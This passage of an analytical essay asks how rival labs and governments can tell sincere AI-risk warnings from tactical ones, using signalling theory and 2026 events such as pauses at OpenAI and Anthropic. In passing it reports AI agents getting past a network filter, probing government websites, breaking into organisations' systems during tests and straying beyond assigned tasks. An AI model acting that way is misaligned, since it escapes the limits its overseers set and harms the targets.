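The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Trump and left out Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not determine which institution they worked for.

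Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category on its scale for influence operations. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that the debate about data centres existed before the operation tried to interfere in it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *OpenAI acusa chineses de usarem ChatGPT para alimentar resistências a data centers*.

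A story about foreign meddling helps OpenAI because it needs data centres. But OpenAI published examples of the posts, and its finding that the campaign had failed weakened the story. In Global Times' *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua took that failure as proof that the accusation was baseless, but the failure shows only that the operation was ineffective.

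X announced a second finding in late August. It had identified about 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted on American AI and energy policy. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) is much stronger than 200 accounts can support, and the article notes that the opposition is real. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. X's owner, Elon Musk, also needs data centres for his AI business.

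Other claims go well beyond these findings. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the local opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that it was starting to feel as if the Chinese Communist Party might be paying for a campaign. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this theory is spreading among Silicon Valley investors despite a lack of evidence. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed opposition to data centres on several platforms for a year and had not seen organised or large-scale influence.

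In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on foreign propaganda against American AI. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of data centre projects in Virginia. The estimate does not show how much of that opposition was foreign.

The suspicion still has some basis. OpenAI points to a precedent from 2022, when a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian mining company that planned a rare-earths plant in Texas. Outside researchers judged that the campaign was meant to damage competitors in an industry that China dominates.

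But the fake accounts in the 2026 cases complained about electricity bills, tariffs and data theft. Neither OpenAI nor X reported any that spread warnings about losing control of AI, the fear Trump called a hoax. The best evidence of Chinese interference therefore concerns a different argument from Amodei's.

### Chinese scientists at the Capitol

Some Americans also distrust Chinese support for international rules on AI. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on the danger AI poses to human survival. Two Chinese scholars joined by video: Zeng Yi, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Sanders had already introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules.

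Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* reported that Sanders, who wanted to slow American AI, was giving a platform to scholars with ties to the Chinese government. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, pointed out Tsinghua's links to the Communist Party. He also noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Blocking the purchase shows that China guards its own AI companies, but it does not show that the scholars' warnings were meant to slow America.

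Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American research centre, made a narrower objection. He respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and he opposed working with an adversary on them. His objection is to who is giving the warnings, and it would not apply if a safety scientist from Canada made the same points.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four speakers agreed that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had not overstated the danger by putting the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The highest estimate came from an American-based speaker, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought the risk of civilisational collapse was probably well above 20 percent. Xue complained that international governance was fragmented. Even if Beijing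 had sent the two Chinese speakers to frighten Americans into stopping, their American hosts gave the more alarming warnings.

Sanders answered his critics, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by pointing to Trump's planned meeting with Xi. He said in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) that if the presidents could talk, the scientists could too.

China's proposals would be a better basis for suspicion. China supports a global body for AI but has not offered to slow its own labs, so it might hope that international rules would constrain the leading country most. But the governance initiative it issued in 2023 commits nobody to slow down, so it would do little to slow the United States.

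### Musk and the pause letter

The open letter of March 2023 is the clearest case of a company founder calling for a pause that would have helped him. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published it on 22 March. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable six-month halt, and a government moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety standards that outsiders could audit.

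Musk was among the most prominent people to sign. According to Nevada company records, he had registered a new company, X.AI, on 9 March, and in July he publicly presented it as a competitor to OpenAI. X.AI had no model to pause, so a halt would have set Musk back very little and given him six months to catch up.

At the company's launch he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but thought this unrealistic, so he would try to build a safer version himself. That explanation is convenient, but he had already helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried about what others might build. When he endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026, he had a large lab of his own to slow, so a real commitment would have required him to give up far more than his signature did in 2023.

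Musk's interest is weak evidence about the letter as a whole, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers who also signed, were not starting rival companies. Sam Altman, whose lab was the letter's obvious target, complained publicly that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. His complaint addressed the proposal itself, and its merit didn't depend on whether Musk had signed.

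### Charges of regulatory capture

The pattern Stigler described, in which industries run regulation for their own benefit, is called regulatory capture. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using the fear to argue for damaging laws. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge that month against Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

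Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that governments should prepare for the risks early. Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger, which is hard to explain as an attempt to help Google.

Ng and LeCun had their own reasons to oppose such laws, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its models. Some evidence supported their accusation. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable systems, and licences tend to favour companies that can afford lawyers. But he had also asked senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. A company that privately resists strict rules may be insincere in praising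 them publicly, but it is not using fear to obtain them.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described his fear of the systems the company builds.

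Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He wrote that the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a strong answer about start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain over competitors of its own size, because a company that already publishes safety plans would spend less to comply with a law that requires them.

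### The stock-market charge

By September 2026, critics had added Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) contends that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

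This is fair evidence about priorities, since a listing would raise money for more computing power, but weaker evidence that the call for a slowdown was meant to help the listing. The listing gives Anthropic reasons both to raise the alarm and to keep quiet. Investors might like a proposal that kept the company in front. But Karpf notes that it is also advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and a slowdown would postpone whatever part of that it can win.

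Karpf objects most sharply to the outside evaluators. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law forces them to, and he expects voluntary ones to fail. He writes that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in fraud. A competitor that agreed would give little weight to an evaluator's assurance that Anthropic had slowed down.

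### Why a frightened firm might want common rules

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a possible answer to Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation. It models firms that compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the firm. When more firms share the same resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

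Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's two states deploy for the same reason.

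An example with invented numbers shows how this bears on the capture charge. Four equal firms compete for a prize worth 10, and each would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If all four race, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4, so even the winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A safety rule that binds all four cuts the chance to 0.1. If only one firm follows the rule, the chance falls only to 0.38, and that firm's chance of winning drops from 25 to 10 percent. If a different rule is so expensive that one firm closes, the other three keep racing with a 0.35 chance of catastrophe. The table gives the expected payoff of one surviving firm, with these risks and with no risk.

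| | The hazard is real | There is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All four firms race | −6.5 | 2.5 |
| This firm alone follows the safety rule | −7.0 | 1.0 |
| All four follow the safety rule | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| An expensive rule removes one competitor | −4.8 | 3.3 |

A firm that fears the hazard gains a great deal from a rule that binds everyone, but loses if it follows the rule alone. It will therefore call for regulation while spending billions on the race, which looks like hypocrisy to outsiders. A firm that knows there is no hazard gains nothing from a rule that binds everyone equally, and would lose a little if the rule delayed its sales, but it does gain from a rule that removes a competitor.

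Support for an equal rule is therefore some evidence of real fear, but support for a lopsided rule is harder to interpret because the frightened firm also gains from it. Similarly, in the Chicago model, consolidation, which leaves fewer firms in the race, can make everyone better off in some circumstances. A company that wants fewer competitors may be after profit, safety or both. Even if having fewer competitors lowered the risk of catastrophe, LeCun's fear that a few companies would control AI would remain.

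The model assumes that firms see both an enormous prize and a possible catastrophe and predicts how they would behave, so it cannot show what any real executive believes. Its firms want common rules out of self-interest. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita claims only that calls for such rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". The result weakens the step in the capture argument from "this company would benefit from regulation" to "this company does not believe its own warning".

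In the model, a firm also has a reason to slow first. If it can convince its competitors that it will put more into safety, they should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's scenario is less encouraging because the other labs respond only in part. In either case, competitors must be able to see that the first firm has slowed, so the independence of Amodei's evaluators matters for how competitors respond as well as for Anthropic's reputation.

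### Rival firms and rival states

Two American companies answer to the same courts, and a lawsuit can expose their private records. Musk's suit against OpenAI, for example, has put years of private emails between its founders on the public record. A lab that invented a test result to frighten its competitors would risk the same exposure, and investors could sue if the invention reached its listing documents. These risks make specific factual claims more believable, but they do little for forecasts, because courts seldom punish guesses about the future, even dishonest ones. Securities law also punishes a company for hiding a risk more readily than for overstating one, so a frightening passage in a prospectus may reflect legal caution more than scientific judgment. No court can make Washington or Beijing open its files to the other, so they rely on spies.

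Staff can also help outsiders check a company's claims. Engineers move between the American labs, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic. RedState reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the people building AI feared it, Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and added that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. That admission is awkward for a company about to sell shares, so a competitor could reasonably take it as a sign that Anthropic's fear is sincere, though it is weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Chinese researchers have less freedom to move or speak out, so an American official who hears a warning from a Chinese lab has few former employees to ask. Harrigan says, for example, that Beijing stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

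Antitrust law makes warnings between firms harder to believe. Competitors who agree to release products more slowly may be breaking the law, because cartels also raise profits by holding back supply. Other companies and regulators therefore always have a reason to suspect a proposal for a joint slowdown. An executive can also call for an agreement knowing that his lawyers may never let him sign it. If the government granted an exemption and the company still refused to sign, its competitors would have reason to doubt that the proposal was sincere. Governments don't face this obstacle because they are free to make treaties with each other.

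Military stakes make the largest difference. A company that slows down over a false alarm loses customers and perhaps its independence. A government may fear that it will lose a war, so it needs to be much surer of the danger before it slows down. The defence ministry in the running example would slow only if the chance of high hazard was above 0.8. If the tests leave room for doubt, even a warner with a perfect record of honesty might not convince it.

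American companies can't separate these two rivalries. OpenAI might believe a warning from Anthropic because it knows Anthropic's engineers and could sue the company. But the same warning also reaches Trump, who sees it as a gift to China, and Chinese editors, who see it as a plan to contain their country. If either government acts on its interpretation, OpenAI has to consider more than whether the warning is true. It may keep racing because Washington wants it to, even if its own scientists agree with Anthropic's.

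## What separates a sincere warning from a tactical one

A warner's actions are often better evidence of its sincerity than what it stands to gain, because a lab that has invented a danger will avoid some sacrifices that a frightened lab would make. An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere warner would take it more often than a tactical one. Critics in Beijing and Washington, however, judged the AI warnings of 2026 mainly by how the warner might benefit.

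The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but schooling takes able people less effort. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of that schooling is equivalent to losing 1.5 in pay for a less able worker and 0.75 for an abler one, only the abler worker gains by getting it. Employers can therefore identify her by her degree, even if she learned nothing useful.

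A pause can also separate a sincere warning from a tactical one. Suppose a lab loses 4 by pausing its own training run and gains 3 if its rival believes the warning and slows. A tactical lab that thinks its run is safe would end up 1 worse off by pausing. A sincere lab that sees a 30 percent chance of its run causing a harm of 10 also avoids an expected loss of 3, so it ends up 2 better off.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, from indices, which observers believe are tied to an actor's capabilities or intentions. A lab's statement of concern is a signal, while idle computers at the lab would be an index. Actors can manipulate indices too; for example, a lab could idle machines it was about to replace.

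Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. The leader can sink costs by incurring them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. A lab that delays a training run sinks costs, because it can't get the lost weeks back. A lab that promises to pause after a bad test ties its hands only if customers, staff or voters would punish it for going ahead. One act can do both, as Slantchev argues about military moves. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds costs that the sender incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. Labs can recover much of their AI security spending in this second way, since it also protects their trade secrets.

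### Five marks of a sincere warning

A lab that slows its own program when it warns a rival gives up something a tactical warner wants to keep, but a lab that is sincerely afraid may also keep going. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, asks whether companies that expect to endanger the world and still build at full speed are a "death cult". Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a plan for careful companies to reach dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks the plan is in practice the same as an open bid for dominance. If he is right, a rival can't tell from a lab's racing whether the lab is sincerely afraid or seeking dominance.

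The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a less drastic pause, in which a lab would stop its capability training, move staff to safety work and products, and resume if its competitors did not follow. A frightened lab has less excuse to refuse this than to refuse an indefinite halt. But Irving concedes that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

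A warner can also show evidence that its rival can check, as *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* recommends. But evidence of danger may also teach the rival how to go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speedup risked giving other developers a roadmap. A sincere lab could well believe that, but a lab protecting its profits would make the same redactions and give the same reason.

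The third mark of a sincere warning is that the warner asks of itself what it asks of its rival. Yet an equal rule can have unequal effects. The 1963 test ban would have set China back far more than the powers that had already tested their bombs. David Sacks made a similar objection to the law that Amodei proposed in November 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, while the makers of small custom models can't. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small developers but not a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

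One sign of sincerity is that the warner keeps its warning separate from demands that would hurt only the rival, such as Amodei's request for chip controls against China. This sign misleads when the warner fears both the rival and the technology and sincerely sees the controls as part of the remedy. Such a warner can still add proposals that bind both sides. According to The Indian Express, Amodei suggested that Washington and Beijing begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and perhaps agree later on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He also expected a wider American lead to make such agreements easier to negotiate, so a Chinese reader might doubt the offer's sincerity.

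The last sign of sincerity is that a lab raises the alarm both when it is behind and when it leads. Its interests change with its rank, so a consistent warning looks less like a tactic. But either position can supply a motive, because a lab that is behind gains if the leader stops, and the leader gains if everyone's place is frozen. The remedy a lab proposes is therefore better evidence of its motives than the alarm. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a six-month halt on models stronger than GPT-4 would have helped it catch up. Anthropic did not join the call for a halt, and Amodei still says that a pause made little sense then. That counts against the idea that he will use any alarm to gain ground, though his call for a slowdown once Anthropic was at the front counts slightly in favour of it.

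### Combining the evidence

A rival can combine these signs by estimating how often sincere and tactical labs would each behave as the warner did. Suppose it starts at even odds that the warner is sincere, and thinks 60 percent of sincere labs and 10 percent of tactical ones would pause their own training in the warner's position. Of 100 labs of each kind, 60 sincere and 10 tactical labs would pause, so a lab that pauses is sincere with probability 60/70, or about 0.86.

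The warner also makes demands aimed only at the rival, as 50 percent of sincere labs and 90 percent of tactical ones would. These demands alone would lower the probability of sincerity to 50/140, or 0.36. If the two acts are independent within each group, 30 sincere labs and 9 tactical ones would do both, so the probability of sincerity is 30/39, or 0.77. That is still above the 0.69 that the rival in the running example needs before it will heed a warning.

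| What the lab does | Sincere labs that would do it | Tactical labs that would do it | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses itself | 60% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Makes demands aimed only at the rival | 50% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Both, if independent | 30% | 9% | 0.77 |
| Both, if pausing and demands are linked as described below | 18% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Does not pause | 40% | 90% | 0.31 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that pausing and making demands are independent. Suppose tactical labs pause only when they expect their demands to repay them, so every tactical lab that pauses also makes demands. Suppose too that sincere labs willing to pause care less about their lead, so only 30 percent of them make demands. The probability that the warning is sincere then falls to 0.64, and the rival keeps racing. The link could also run the other way, because a sincere lab that pauses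 has more to fear from being overtaken. If 80 percent of such labs asked for controls on the rival, while 10 percent of tactical labs still paused and 90 percent of those made demands, the probability would rise to 0.84.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a rival that starts at even odds that the warning is sincere needs to see conduct about 2.3 times as likely from a sincere lab as from a tactical one. The rival can argue more productively about that ratio than about the warner's character.

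### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model would be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

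According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the tighter rules caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Because that burden is ongoing, the monitoring is a better sign of lasting concern than a two-week stop.

But security alone could explain the August pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and almost any firm would try to prevent a repeat. If 95 percent of sincere labs and 85 percent of tactical ones would stop in those circumstances, the pause raises the probability of sincerity only from 0.50 to 0.53. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to finish quickly. Altman wrote on 7 August that the company was working to make Astra generally available and needed only a little longer. According to OpenAI's *Path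 to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, and it began releasing Astra six days later.

OpenAI's reputation was also at stake. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes that the pause followed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied doing so. A public pause was a useful response whether or not the report was accurate.

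OpenAI paused work a second time in September. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in training had got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Either incident would give OpenAI a security reason to stop, and the intrusions on government sites would also give it a legal reason.

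OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence of concern. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company might also shelve such a model because customers would complain or sue, but OpenAI gave up sales while its competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, so the decision was probably less of a performance than a company manifesto would have been, though companies can arrange leaks.

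OpenAI took all these steps alone, and antitrust law gives labs a reason to act alone even when they would prefer to stop together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. A lawyer might advise a lab against saying "we will stop if you do", although a rival would learn more from that offer than from a short pause.

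### Anthropic's pledge and its evaluators

In February 2026, before it made new commitments, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new text, under which Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

In Fearon's terms, Anthropic untied its hands when it dropped its promise to stop even if others carried on. The obvious explanation is commercial, since keeping the promise could have made it lose the race. But a frightened lab might also drop such a promise, because stopping alone adds little safety if others continue. A purely tactical lab might even have kept it as advertising until it needed to break it. The change is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it helps a rival predict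 what Anthropic will do, which is likely to be to end its restraint when it loses its lead.

A tied-hands signal also depends on somebody punishing the broken promise, and here the punishment was slow. On 18 November, nine months after Anthropic abandoned the pledge, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included two Nobel laureates, and the abandoned pledge was among their complaints. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares the next day.

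Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in August it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic therefore had the same security reasons to pause as OpenAI, and its pause is equally weak evidence of a deeper fear.

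Anthropic's agreement with outside evaluators is better evidence of its willingness to let others check its claims. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

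These terms are stricter for Anthropic than those METR worked under before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered an August document under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely, although Anthropic made no redactions. A lab with something to hide would find that veto hard to give up. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs are still not providing the full access they promised.

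Anthropic had other reasons to admit evaluators. The company was about to sell shares, and investors may like an outside endorsement. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. The law is a weaker explanation, since no statute required the company to admit them, and Amodei promised to do so 17 days before companies signed the White House Accord.

Even an unflattering result can be hard to interpret. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. A company that only wanted to look cautious would not have welcomed that finding. But Mint reports that Anthropic's listing documents advertised a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, and the finding supports that sales pitch.

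### Six weeks in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei offered a new set of steps as costly signals, describing them "as a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wanted Congress to adopt.

Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to train and run its most sensitive models only on restricted computing clusters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic found and fixed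 more than 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is stronger evidence of belief than the August pauses, because a lab that saw no danger would have had less reason to stop. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to the plan, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei concedes will make up part of the lost time.

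*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, makes the most detailed case against taking the delay as a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The company had already listed the delay as a risk in its October prospectus. Its products arrived on schedule, with Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the listing. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day.

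The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, and Anthropic told them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger accepts that the company did delay something. It is harder to tell how much a lab issuing a tactical warning would have minded the delay. Anthropic said the delay was partly meant to protect its model weights from theft, which serves its commercial interests whatever it thinks about loss of control. METR's staff inside the company could make the delay much more informative by confirming when the run started.

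The 14-day waiting period is a weaker signal. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the waiting periods would gain humanity only 84 days over six more generations of models. A sincere lab might reasonably wait for its rivals before accepting the longer period, since it would lose ground by acting alone. But even if that explains the shorter period, 14 days is weak evidence of sincerity. Safety research is also exempt, and the company itself decides which research counts.

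A company's private requests are usually better evidence of its sincerity than its public statements, because they aren't worded to impress a rival. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, which Politico reported on in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the danger was imminent and threatened over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. In his November essay, Amodei asked for broader powers and wanted states to remain free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its position after criticism, since one of its policy staff had already promised to revise the language on state rules, or it may want less from Congress than it asks for in public.

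### Making a rival safer

A tactical warner wants to slow its rival, so it gains nothing by helping the rival work more safely at the same speed. An offer of such help is evidence that a warning is sincere, because few tactical warners would make one.

During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union learn about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech in 1962. The locks made it less likely that a rogue officer would start a war, which would have harmed Americans too, but they did not reduce the number of Soviet weapons or delay new ones.

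In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why states have not shared nuclear safety technology with rivals more often, since an accidental detonation anywhere threatens everyone. He finds a mixed record and attributes much of it to how complex the technology is. A speech can convey a simple idea, but a complex safety system requires engineers on both sides to exchange practical know-how, which depends on trust they have already built.

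The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had also decided against sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s because officials feared teaching a rival too much. The newspaper described the same concern about Pakistan after 2001, as well as Pakistani suspicion that American equipment might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons. Refusing to share safety technology is therefore weak evidence that a warning was tactical, and a rival may see an offer to share it as a trap.

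The overlap between safety and capability is harder to avoid in AI, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that Washington may be wiser to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical methods. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 fits this advice. It would require little of either side, so its existence is weak evidence of sincerity. Using it to report an embarrassing accident would be stronger evidence, because the reporting government would be taking a real risk.

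Such habits are easy to lose. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, and NTI now helps sustain unofficial talks between experts there.

### What a sacrifice can't settle

A pause is weaker evidence of sincerity when a lab has a long lead or when the delay mostly protects its own secrets, because more tactical labs would then be willing to pause too. If the share of tactical labs that would pause rises from 10 to 30 percent, a pause alone gives a 0.67 probability that the warning is sincere, just short of the 0.69 the rival needs. If the lab also makes one-sided demands, the probability falls to 0.53. A pause therefore deserves more weight when the leader's margin is thin and its competitors are still releasing new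 models.

Even a perfect sacrifice shows only that the warner believes the warning. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. The company may have been sincere, but that did not mean GPT-2 was dangerous. In the running example, a rival that is certain the warner is sincere puts the chance of high hazard at 0.71 after a warning, because sincere warners raise a false alarm in only a tenth of safe cases. If they did so in half of safe cases, the figure would be 0.33, and the rival would be right to keep racing. More sacrifice from the warner wouldn't change this, so the rival would need better tests.

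A lab that is behind has little to sacrifice, which makes its sincerity harder to show. Musk's new company had no model to pause when he signed the open letter in March 2023, so even if he was sincere, he could not have shown it by pausing one. Applying the tests of sincerity mechanically would favour warnings from labs with more to give up and discount the rest. A laggard can still give its rival evidence to check, admit inspectors before it has impressive results to show, or promise in advance to stop at the level where it wants the leader to stop. By making that promise, it would give up the chance to overtake the leader while the leader waits, which is what a tactical laggard would be hoping for.
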